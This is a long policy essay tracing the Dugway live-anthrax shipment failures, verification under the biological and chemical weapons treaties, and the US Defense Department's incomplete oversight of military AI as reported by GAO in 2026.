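The last warning came in June 2014, when scientists at the CDC, itself the regulator, moved anthrax they had not properly killed into a lower-security laboratory and may have exposed 70 workers. White House staff then urged every agency with such laboratories to review its safety practices. Hassell told Representative Gene Green that, after this accident, the Pentagon had not instructed its laboratories to check their own methods of killing anthrax.

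Senior officials had heard little about Dugway's earlier mistakes. Crosse testified that the 2015 discovery was the first incident of its kind that the Pentagon had tracked at a senior level. According to the U.S. Army investigators, Dugway's leaders had blamed outsiders for earlier accidents or played down their seriousness in reports to headquarters.

### Two inquiries, two accounts of the staff

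Work ordered a 30-day review within a week of the discovery. The panel included experts from several government departments, the FBI, universities and industry. It compared the protocols of all four laboratories and found that Dugway tested the smallest share. In July 2015 it reported that staff had mostly followed their written procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate. The panel thought the main failure was the test, because some spores occasionally survive irradiation and the test is meant to find them. It blamed no individual. Work called the affair "a massive institutional failure" when he presented the results, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD’s Live Anthrax Incident ‘Will Never Happen Again’* (2015).

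The Army then investigated who was accountable. Major General Paul Ostrowski's team spent five days at Dugway in August and reported in December. It found that complacency had set in by 2008 at the latest and that staff did not always follow the rules. Some had "manipulated and carelessly generated" documents supporting the death certificates. The laboratory had cut staff, given those who remained extra duties and put too little money into quality control. The team named twelve people the Army should consider holding accountable: five leaders (including two former commanders of Dugway), four people with oversight duties and three technicians.

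Where the two accounts differ, Ostrowski's is more credible. The July panel had a month and focused on whether laboratories followed their own protocols, while the Army team looked at how individuals had behaved over several years. The Army team also sampled laboratory surfaces and found contamination outside the containment area. It told the CDC, which inspected Dugway again and suspended its registration for anthrax on 28 August, then for all select agents three days later.

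The Army's main conclusion, that no individual or institution was directly responsible for the shipments, is harder to accept. Its reason was that "gaps in science" had also contributed, as Ostrowski put it at a press conference reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD To Change Anthrax Testing, Inactivation*. This has some basis, since damaged spores may repair themselves over time and some of the lots Dugway retested were up to ten years old, so a better test might not have caught them when they were new. But gaps in science don't explain why Dugway shipped anthrax in 2007 after a test had detected live spores in it.

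Ostrowski's team also explained why inspectors had missed the problem. The inspectors came every two or three years, usually with notice, and laboratories prepared heavily and cut back their work with select agents before each visit. The inspectors read procedures and looked at the building and its cleanliness, but did not examine how staff produced the killed anthrax.

### An evaluation already under way

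The Department of Defense Inspector General began evaluating the Pentagon's biological laboratories in December 2014, five months before the private company found live spores. Dugway was one of the six sites its staff visited. The evaluation neither prevented nor discovered the shipments, and its design made discovery unlikely even if the evaluators did their work well. They examined whether the armed services applied safety policy consistently and inspected their laboratories properly. They did not themselves inspect biological safety in high-containment laboratories, and they excluded special access programs.

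The April 2016 report was nevertheless the best account of why the many inspections had achieved so little. The Army, Navy and Air Force each used their own standards. Navy inspectors visited one laboratory within a month of the CDC and APHIS because the Navy had not coordinated with the two agencies. Another Navy laboratory, housed inside an Army one, went more than three years without a visit from an armed-service inspector general because the Navy had not arranged access. Even when military and civilian inspectors inspected a laboratory together, they separately read most of the same documents and wrote separate reports, and the laboratory had to answer both.

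Many inspectors also lacked expertise. The Air Force team had no full-time specialist in biological materials, so it borrowed experts, some of whose expertise was in other fields. One researcher who had worked as an inspector said that inexperienced teams just went through checklists.

The evaluators found that no armed service had a formal process for checking that faults stayed fixed after inspectors marked them as closed. Dugway failed an inspection in 2011, partly because of problems with killing, shipping or transferring pathogens. A later Army inspection did not review the laboratory's protocols for any of these. Similarly, Navy inspectors did not examine all the faults that had led to a temporary shutdown at an overseas laboratory in 2012.

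The inspector general also disagreed with part of the July 2015 review. The panel had wanted inspection teams to assess the science behind laboratory protocols and to include staff from the commands that ran the laboratories. The inspector general objected to people inspecting laboratories in their own chain of command, and doubted that any team could check dozens of protocols in a few days. He suggested that scientists from one military laboratory review another's protocols, and that inspectors only confirm that these reviews had taken place. This division of labour is sensible, though reviewers from a small group of laboratories with the same funders may be reluctant to criticise one another.

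### Eighteen of 35 recommendations

Congress asked GAO to find out whether the Pentagon had acted on the Army's report. By the time GAO published its audit in September 2018, the Pentagon had put the Secretary of the Army in charge of biological safety across all its laboratories, a responsibility nobody had held before 2015. The Army's Surgeon General ran the program through a new office. Laboratory staff told GAO that communication had improved, although some complained about the extra paperwork.

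GAO asked the Pentagon about 35 of the 39 recommendations in the Army's report, leaving out four that concerned individual accountability. The Pentagon said it had carried out 18 of the 35 by March 2018, including seven of the twelve it considered most urgent, and was working on the rest. GAO did not independently judge whether the actions solved the underlying problems.

GAO found that the Pentagon had no way of judging whether its reforms made laboratories safer, because the new office tracked only which tasks were complete and which were late. One reform was a mentoring program for laboratory staff. An official could appoint the mentors and mark the task as done without anyone learning whether new technicians made fewer mistakes. GAO pointed to a better model in the Pentagon's tracking of reforms to its nuclear forces, which recorded the problem behind each recommendation and a measure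 of whether the action had helped.

The Pentagon lifted its ban on producing and shipping killed anthrax in the summer of 2017, without waiting for such a measure. Laboratories then had to follow a Select Agent Program policy on killing anthrax, which addressed one of the main gaps that the 2015 inquiries identified.

### Testers inside a development centre

One reform created a new risk. Besides producing killed anthrax, the Dugway laboratory tested defensive equipment against live agents and had the only chamber of its kind for this work. In 2016 the Army transferred the laboratory from its test command to the Edgewood Chemical Biological Center in Maryland, whose staff had more experience with dangerous pathogens. The laboratory stayed in Utah and was renamed the BioTesting Division.

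Edgewood's main job was research and development, so the testers now worked for an organisation whose products they might have to judge. Suppose Edgewood developed an anthrax detector and the BioTesting Division found that it often failed in dusty air. The division's superiors would want the detector to succeed. Without asking anyone to falsify a result, they could delay the dusty-air trials, ask for fewer of them or call the failures unusual. GAO had seen long-standing disputes in other military programs over how many tests to run and when, what data to collect and what conclusions the data supported. It also worried that the division might test Edgewood's products ahead of other customers'.

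The Army knew about the problem. The transfer agreement called for a plan to handle conflicts of interest, but nearly two years later nobody had written one. Officials said there was no hurry because the division had lost its registration and could not test select agents for at least another year or two. A senior Edgewood official admitted that the issue remained unresolved. The test command had also considered transferring its chemical testing to Edgewood but decided against it, partly because putting testers and developers under the same command could compromise independence. The same reasoning seems to apply to biological testing.

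Before 2015, the laboratory was independent of the people who developed detectors, but it also made killed anthrax, tested its own product and signed the certificates. Nobody outside Dugway had to check a batch before it shipped. Similarly, separating a government AI model's test team from its developers would not be enough if the test team also built its own systems and approved them for release.

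### The recommendations today

GAO made four recommendations in 2018 and now lists all of them as implemented. The Pentagon wrote a strategic plan for 2020 to 2024 with goals, deadlines and measures of progress. This plan satisfied the recommendation for a strategy and helped satisfy the one about checking whether reforms worked. The Pentagon also finished an overdue study of its laboratories for Congress in August 2019.

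The Army settled the question of independence that same month by moving the BioTesting Division from Edgewood's research directorate to another of the centre's directorates, and GAO accepted this. The testers no longer report to the researchers whose products they test, but both groups still work for the same centre, so the move is a weaker safeguard than returning the testers to a separate command.

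GAO closed the recommendation on effectiveness because the Pentagon now had a process for judging its reforms. Having a process does not show that the reforms worked, and the 2019 shutdown of USAMRIID, which was part of the same safety program, gives reason to doubt that they did.

The danger of another mass shipment has probably fallen because the Pentagon office that had supplied killed anthrax to outside laboratories stopped producing, storing and distributing such materials.

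## International declarations and inspections under the biological and chemical weapons treaties

The inspectors who missed the fault at Dugway worked for the same government as the laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 give other governments a right to ask questions. Each treaty bans a whole class of weapons, but only the chemical treaty created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

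| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Declarations | Yearly, with no check on their truth | Required by law and open to inspection |
| Permanent staff | A support unit of four | An international inspectorate |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons stores, destruction plants and chemical factories |
| If a member suspects cheating | Consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | The same, or a challenge inspection |

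### A ban without inspectors

The biological treaty lets states keep dangerous pathogens for protective or other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is legal depends largely on what its owners intend. The treaty has no inspections. Leitenberg (1996) points out in *Biological Weapons Arms Control* that the Soviet Union refused to consider foreign inspectors on its territory until the late 1980s. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

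In 1986 members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly declarations as a confidence-building measure, and in 1991 they extended the forms. Each government lists its high-containment laboratories, biological defence programs and vaccine plants, and reports unusual disease outbreaks and any past weapons work. Countries face no penalty for filing nothing. Fewer than half of members filed for most of the treaty's history, though in recent years somewhat more than half of the roughly 190 members have.

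The first Soviet declaration, in October 1987, named five laboratories under the defence ministry, including the one in Sverdlovsk. The laboratories were real, but a year earlier the Soviet ambassador had told the other treaty members that his country had no biological weapons and did no research to produce them. The 1989 declaration and the disclosures of Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected that year, exposed a second, supposedly civilian network of laboratories. The declarations told foreign governments where laboratories were, but those governments needed a defector to learn what happened inside them. US officials complained that Russia's first account of its past program, filed in 1992, was in some respects worse than the Soviet submission of 1988.

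### American projects missing from the forms

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, a Pentagon agency had built a small production plant from parts anyone could buy. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to test the American vaccine against it.

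Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke defended the work as legal. According to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, she said that the Nevada plant had made only harmless substitutes and that work on the strain would not start until officials had completed legal reviews and briefed Congress. Some outside experts thought the projects broke the treaty. The bomblet is the hardest to defend, because the treaty's exception for protective purposes covers pathogens and toxins, while a separate clause bans devices designed to deliver them for hostile use. Intelligence officials replied that the model lacked a fuse and other parts, so it could not have worked as a bomb.

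Even if all three projects were legal, they should have appeared in the American declarations. The declarations were not public at the time, but diplomats told Jenni Rissanen, who wrote about the Geneva talks in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*, that the United States had left the projects out. A foreign government that read about the Nevada plant in a newspaper could not tell whether it was a defensive experiment or the start of a weapons program. American officials had complained for years about the same kind of omission by Moscow. Allied governments were angry in private, but the attacks of 11 September came a week later, and according to the Acronym Institute, sympathy for the United States kept them from complaining openly.

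### Russia opens some of its doors

The most ambitious attempt to check a biological program by agreement began with Pasechnik's defection. David Kelly, a former head of microbiology at Porton Down, took part in every visit that followed and described them in the same VERTIC yearbook.

Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had told them, and he invited them to see four institutes of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation, in January 1991. Long negotiations over access gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technicians said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. Ken Alibek, who was on the Soviet side during these visits and later defected, confirmed that his colleagues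 had deceived the visitors.

A Soviet team visited four sites in the United States that December, including Dugway and the Army laboratory at Fort Detrick. It found dilapidated storage bunkers and derelict equipment left over from the program President Nixon had ended, and claimed that the Americans were keeping a capability in reserve.

In September 1992 the three governments formalized the visits. Russia agreed to let British and American teams into any non-military biological site at any time if they protected commercial secrets. It also announced that it had halved the staff of its military biological programs and cut their research budget by 30%. Leitenberg notes that President Yeltsin and his military adviser had promised in February to cut the budget to zero.

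The first test was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's former institute in November 1992. Senior Russian academics were supposed to investigate while British and American officials observed, but the officials asked the questions while the academics watched. The academics then concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper.

### What the visitors saw in 1993 and 1994

British and American teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993 and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. A British minister later gave the UK Parliament the dates but refused to name the sites, citing commercial confidentiality, though Kelly's account names all four. The teams were supposed to give only 24 hours' notice, but they often gave it on a Friday for a Monday visit.

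Most of the trouble came from the definition of a site. The visitors were entitled to see four sites. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, the plants shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors, but Russia treated each legal entity as a separate site, so a team that wanted to see a neighbouring organisation's building would have had to give up a visit elsewhere. At Pokrov, officials denied that the plant was connected to a nearby research institute.

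The visits still produced evidence. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the teams saw large production lines in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling equipment. An ordinary vaccine or pesticide factory has little use for these. Kelly concluded that the sites had been part of a weapons program after the treaty came into force in 1975. But the teams found no "smoking gun" and could not establish whether Russia was still running a program in secret.

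In February and March 1994, Russian teams made return visits to two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, in Indiana and Connecticut, and to a government animal disease laboratory off the coast of New York. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene personally before it would let the Russians in. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry.

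The only visit to a British site, Evans Medical in Liverpool, went much better. Russia suspected the company of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. With government advisers present, the company gave the Russians broad access and showed that it had never done anything the treaty prohibited.

### Why the visits stopped

Gorbachev's original invitation set no conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet officials were indicating that they expected return visits. Britain and the United States wanted only to investigate a suspected violation. Kelly accepts that reciprocity kept the process going and probably made it easier for Russian directors to open their institutes. But it let Moscow answer every question with an accusation of its own. Russia also had many more suspicious sites than the other two countries, so exchanging equal numbers of visits could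 never have covered them.

The most important sites were military, and Biopreparat was peripheral to the program. In 1994 the British, American and Russian governments began negotiating rules for visits to the Russian defence ministry's laboratories. The draft rules limited each visit to two days and did not let a team see all of a location. At a meeting in London that April, the British and Americans gave confidential accounts of their own former weapons programs, but the Russians did not. Russia gave a presentation in Moscow that autumn, but it fell well short of what the others had expected.

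According to Leitenberg, Russia agreed in principle in May 1995 to open its military sites that August. Nobody had been inside them by May 1996. The last event Kelly records is an April 1996 letter from Russian foreign minister Yevgeny Primakov to US secretary of state Warren Christopher, who never answered it. Russia's refusals were the main reason the effort failed, but Washington also had other business with Moscow and stopped pursuing the matter.

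### Kelly's lessons

Kelly thought the visits had depended on intelligence. Nearly everything in a biological plant can have an innocent explanation, so visitors need to know beforehand what a room was used for and which official is likely to lie about it. Pasechnik and Alibek supplied much of that knowledge. Visitors to a military computing centre would face the same problem, because the machines would look alike whatever they were running.

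He also wanted states to give a full account of any past program, in confidence if necessary. The forms under the biological treaty require too little information to show how large a program was or whether the state has dismantled it. Without a full account, inspectors have to compare what they see with intelligence reports, and people who interpret those reports differently will also disagree about what the inspectors found. This happened with Russia, where by 2002 Western assessments of the program ranged from still operating to impossible to revive.

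The agreement had introduced managed access, rules that let inspectors settle a question while the host protected unrelated secrets. Kelly judged that managed access had essentially failed in Russia because it requires a high level of cooperation, and that misusing it creates new suspicion. The visit to Evans Medical supports his view, since a host with nothing to hide chose to show more than it had to. A serious limitation of Kelly's account is that outsiders cannot compare his conclusions with what his colleagues wrote at the time, because the teams' reports are classified.

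### The protocol that Washington rejected

While the visits to Russia were failing, other members were trying to add inspections to the biological treaty. A group of experts assessed 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that combinations of them would help (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*). Talks on a binding protocol began in 1995. Six years later, the draft still contained more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, then proposed a compromise text. Under it, states would declare their biodefence programs and other relevant sites, accept visits to some of them, and face an investigation if another member accused them of a violation.

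On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention "even with changes". In his speech, reproduced in International Information Programs' *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued mainly that the protocol would not catch states that broke the treaty and would expose the commercial and defence secrets of states that complied.

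The first argument was partly about the number of facilities. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands capable of relevant work, possibly tens of thousands. Suppose a country has 10,000, declares 500 of them and receives 50 visits a year. If both selections were random, a given facility would have a 0.5% chance of a visit in any year. A secret weapons laboratory would not be visited, because its owners would not declare it. Most visits would also take place in countries with large, open biotechnology industries, which Mahley considered the least likely to cheat.

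The United States had also run trials, which Alan Zelicoff, a member of the US delegation until 1999, describes in *An Impractical Protocol*. Between 1994 and 1996, teams inspected vaccine plants, university laboratories and biodefence centres that were unfamiliar to them. According to Zelicoff, only investigations of specific allegations of biological weapons use gave reliable answers. After general visits to sites that were obeying the treaty, inspectors were less confident than before that the sites were doing so. Laboratories rarely kept central records of their organisms, so their declarations contained innocent errors that looked like concealment.

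Mahley's second argument concerned secrecy. States that declared all of their defensive work would reveal where their defences were weak, but if they declared only part of it, a cheat could hide a program in the rest. Inspectors might also infer a company's trade secrets from the layout of its plant.

Most other delegations disagreed. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, count more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states as supporting Tóth's text shortly before Mahley spoke. Pearson and his colleagues argue that nobody had promised a complete solution, but that a state that cheated would have been more likely to be caught because it would have had to make declarations and answer questions about gaps in them. They also found it odd that in November John Bolton, a senior US official, accused several members by name of breaking the treaty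 but would not say whether Washington would use the treaty's consultation procedure against them. Cuba had used that procedure in 1997 to pursue an allegation against the United States.

The American case against random visits is strong, and Kelly's experience supports it, because his teams learned most when defectors had told them what to look for. But his experience is also a reason to keep the protocol's investigations of specific accusations. Zelicoff expected Washington to seek a smaller agreement built around these, though he warned that a simple majority of the proposed executive council could block an investigation. The visit to Evans Medical also shows that an innocent company can clear itself, which the American trials had put in doubt.

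Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have collapsed even without US opposition. Russia wanted to permit fixed quantities of pathogens and to exclude evidence from defectors. Its delegates repeated the story that tainted meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, years after Yeltsin had admitted the truth. Iran, China and others demanded an end to Western export controls. Ward is probably right that these disputes would have continued past the summer, though Mahley's refusal to negotiate further spared the other governments having to defend their demands.

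The newspaper report on the three secret projects came out six weeks after Mahley's speech and led many people to suspect that the United States had rejected the protocol to hide them. Mahley had said openly that he wanted to protect biodefence secrets, so no hidden motive is needed to explain the rejection. The report does suggest that other members had good reason to ask about some of those secrets.

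### A working group close to its deadline

Members did not seriously return to the subject until 2022, when they set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block its report. It had agreed on about half of its draft by December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), a service that reports on the meetings. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) puts the figure at about 70% by the February session. By the end of the August session, delegates had formally or informally accepted 93.5% of the text. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a conference of all members is due to consider the result in 2027.

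That percentage makes the group look closer to agreement than it is. Every paragraph is provisional until delegates accept the whole report, and they have left the hardest ones until last. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes disputes over trade restrictions, which future decisions should need consensus, and whether verification measures might be "legally-binding", a phrase the United States questioned. Russia and Iran had raised objections in earlier sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

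Even if countries reached an agreement, inspections would not begin soon. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chairman circulated that October, proposed another group to work out verification measures such as compulsory declarations, visits and investigations. The new group would report to the conference due in 2032. The draft's more immediate improvements were modest and included a regular review of the yearly declaration forms, help for countries that struggle to complete them, and an increase in the support unit from four people to seven.

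### Counting chemical weapons

Under the chemical treaty, members must declare any chemical weapons they hold and any plants that have made them since 1946. They must also declare civilian factories that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts. The lists, called schedules, range from nerve agents with almost no peaceful use to ingredients that industry uses in large quantities. OPCW inspectors visit the factories to check the declarations.

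Inspectors check a country's chemical weapons against its declared inventory, seal them and watch the country destroy them. Nobody did this with the CIA's shellfish toxin in 1970. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in Kentucky, and the OPCW confirmed that all 72,304 tonnes declared by eight countries had been destroyed. Russia had held more than half of the total. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of April 2012, but the inspectors knew how much remained because they had counted it.

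In his introduction to the 2002 yearbook, Trevor Findlay of VERTIC wrote that the inspectorate's checks on the destruction of old, declared weapons had gradually displaced checks that nobody was building new ones. The inspectorate also depended on its members for money, and in 2002 the United States withheld its contributions until the other members dismissed the director-general, José Bustani. Findlay thought there was enough evidence of mismanagement to justify a change of leader, but he likened the method to blackmail.

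### Managed access and the unused challenge

The chemical treaty specifies how a host may protect its secrets during an inspection. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors choose a sample of rooms instead of seeing all of them. It may also limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. Inspectors have "blinded" instruments for these tests, with software that checks a sample against a restricted database and reports only the result.

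Suppose inspectors suspect that a pesticide factory is making a nerve agent. The company covers its control panels to keep others from copying its process. The inspectors pick the rooms they want to enter, take a sample, and test it with an instrument that detects banned agents without revealing the recipe for the pesticide. If the company keeps them out of a room, the government must make every reasonable effort to address their concern another way.

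These rules matter most in a challenge inspection, in which one member demands a visit to any site in another, declared or not. The host has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. But the host can dispute the site's boundary and delay entry for up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country, which is long enough to move a small quantity of material.

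No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused could claim innocence and demand an inspection in return. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but no one knows from experience whether an inspection would expose one.

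### Why chemistry was easier to check

Armies that planned to use chemical weapons needed thousands of tonnes of them, and stocks of that size fill bunkers that inspectors can count. A biological program, however, can destroy its stock and grow another from a vial. Zelicoff pointed out that earlier arms treaties had covered things that inspectors could count, see or measure, or that do not occur in nature. Toxic chemicals meet the last condition, but anthrax does not because it occurs in soil.

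Chemical and biological weapons also differ in where they can be made. Mahley explained that the ingredients of chemical weapons are corrosive and poisonous, so a limited number of recognisable plants make them. The chemical weapons treaty could require members to declare every such plant, and an undeclared one would be suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be diverted to weapons work.

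The chemical industry accepted inspections, which helped persuade the United States to join. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector whom Revill and colleagues quote, attributed the industry's acceptance partly to "historical guilt" over its part in chemical warfare. Biotechnology companies felt no such guilt, and the Pfizer visits had hardened their opposition. Kelly lists the biotechnology industry's reaction among the causes of the American decision in 2001.

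The OPCW has a standing inspectorate, which the earlier visits to Russia lacked. Kelly's teams on those visits had at most 15 people, including interpreters, and most had little experience of inspecting. They reported only to London and Washington. OPCW inspectors train for the work, use agreed methods and report to an organisation that belongs to all its members, so a host finds it harder to dismiss their findings as a rival's propaganda.

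Physical differences are only part of the explanation. Governments could have given the biological treaty a permanent team to investigate suspicious outbreaks without solving the problem of routine inspections, but they have not.

### Syria and the Novichok agents

Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW soon found gaps in the declaration. Syria amended it repeatedly over the following years, but the inspectors never accepted it as accurate and complete. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017 and had also dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical that is not on the treaty's schedules. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell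 in December 2024, the new authorities offered access, and the OPCW said it had information about more than 100 other sites that might have been connected to the program.

In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stock. Six months later someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July 2018 after contact with a discarded bottle of the poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

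The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned Novichok agents, because it prohibits any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. But they were not on the treaty's schedules of listed chemicals, so routine inspections were not designed to look for them. An instrument blinded to show only matches with its database would not have reported an agent missing from that database. Robert Mathews had warned in the 2002 VERTIC yearbook that the OPCW lacked reference data even for most of the chemicals in the listed families. Members added Novichok agents to the schedules in November 2019.

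Routine inspections could therefore account for 40,000 tonnes of declared Russian weapons but could not find an amount that fit in a perfume bottle. The inspectorate was more useful after the attack, when Britain invited it to take its own samples and its laboratories confirmed within six weeks which poison the attackers had used. After the Sverdlovsk leak, no international body had the right or the staff to do the same, and foreign scientists waited 13 years to examine the evidence in the city.

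## How AI in defence and intelligence agencies is overseen now

No treaty requires governments to declare their military AI or let foreign inspectors examine it, so any oversight has to come from within the country that builds it. Most of what outsiders know about this oversight comes from the United States, where auditors publish some of their findings and the Pentagon has released its main AI policies. Between 2020 and 2023 the Pentagon drew up detailed plans for supervising AI. By April 2026 it had carried out little more than half of the main plan, and its leaders had decided that moving slowly was the greater danger.

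### An unfinished plan

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In May 2021 the deputy defense secretary issued a memorandum with six "tenets" for putting them into practice, which call for department-wide oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things. The Pentagon calls this approach Responsible AI. According to GAO's October 2026 report, a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and naming a lead official in each part of the department. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's own records listed 29 of the 64 as unfinished in April 2026.

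The tenets have limited formal authority. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a formal department instruction, although the Pentagon had signalled that staff should follow them (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads this work, had reports of 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, and its officials told GAO that the true number was probably higher. An inspector who worked from that list would miss any unreported uses, just as staff at Fort Detrick missed thousands of vials by checking only the ones in their database.

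A council of officials from across the department is supposed to coordinate Responsible AI. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news report on GAO's findings. The AI office attributed the gap to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during that time. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others had done. The council now meets again, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

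The AI office is also short of staff for the work. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026. Officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the others during its current restructuring.

That restructuring began in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the AI office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The head of the office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. The office already had the awkward job of both promoting AI and overseeing its use. Now, if it finds a serious fault in a research project, it may have to raise it with the official in charge of research. The Army created a similar conflict when it put Dugway's testers under a development centre.

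GAO recommended a charter for the council and a solution to the staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. It had done neither by 22 October, but the report had come out only eight days earlier. GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing were still open in May 2026, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the Pentagon will act. In December 2023 GAO had found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, so it could not forecast how many people it would need.

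### What ten project teams told GAO

Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department, including the armed services, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and two intelligence agencies, and asked each about one use of AI. The uses ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents, and some were at an early stage.

| Subject | Answers from the ten respondents |
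|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Project requirements | Four said that none matched the Responsible AI tenets |

The first two rows are encouraging, but they cover only documents. Dugway also had written procedures, and those did not show whether its tests worked. The answers on risk are easy to misread too. A team that has identified a risk has at least looked for one, but the four that had found none may have safe systems or may not have looked hard.

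The Marine Corps said in a written answer that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. If that is true elsewhere, the people building the most sensitive systems have to check them without the tools the Pentagon developed for this. The Air Force complained in its own answer that it had too little information about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of companies' proprietary models. So even an official with every necessary clearance may be unable to find out how a system was made, because the supplier regards that as a trade secret.

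GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The answers were also self-reported, and most date from before January 2026, when the defense secretary told the department to move faster on AI.

### A new meaning for "responsible AI"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the new strategy on 9 January 2026. The memorandum deals with Responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Department of War, 2026). Until then the term had mostly described the department's own duties to test and monitor its systems and keep them within the law, but Hegseth used it mainly to describe what suppliers must provide. Their models should have no ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and no usage policies that limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into the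 department's AI contracts, and told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

The old tenets remain, and GAO measured the department against them in October, but the memorandum makes them easier to set aside. It requires staff to eliminate "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, which checks whether a system works as claimed. It also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Since the tenets come from a memo, the board could presumably waive them, though it could not waive a law such as the 1969 one on open-air nerve agent tests.

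Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. If a company made a special version of a new model for classified work, testers would have a few weeks at most to examine that version, and the AI office would be reporting to its superiors on how quickly it had deployed the model. The strategy's measures cover speed, usage and effect on missions, but not the number of faults found or fixed.

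Hegseth argues that in a race with rivals, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Delay does have drawbacks, and the Pentagon had always promoted Responsible AI partly as a way to speed up adoption, on the theory that soldiers will use systems they trust. But to compare the two risks, someone has to estimate both, and an office with three of its ten posts filled is poorly equipped to do that.

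(GAO had earlier credited the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy with meeting the intent of a recommendation, partly because it included principles from GAO's own accountability framework. Three years later the department had a strategy with different priorities.)

### What an inspector general may look at

The Pentagon's inspector general can audit any program in the department, with one large exception. In most departments, under the U.S. Code's *Inspectors General*, the head may not stop the inspector general from starting or finishing an investigation. The Secretary of Defense may. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* gives the secretary this power over work that needs information about any of the following:

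- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- criminal investigations by other parts of the department that relate to national security
- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

Almost any classified AI project would involve at least one of these. Before blocking the inspector general's work, the secretary must determine that doing so is necessary to preserve the country's national security interests. The inspector general then has 30 days to report the block to several committees of Congress, and the secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons.

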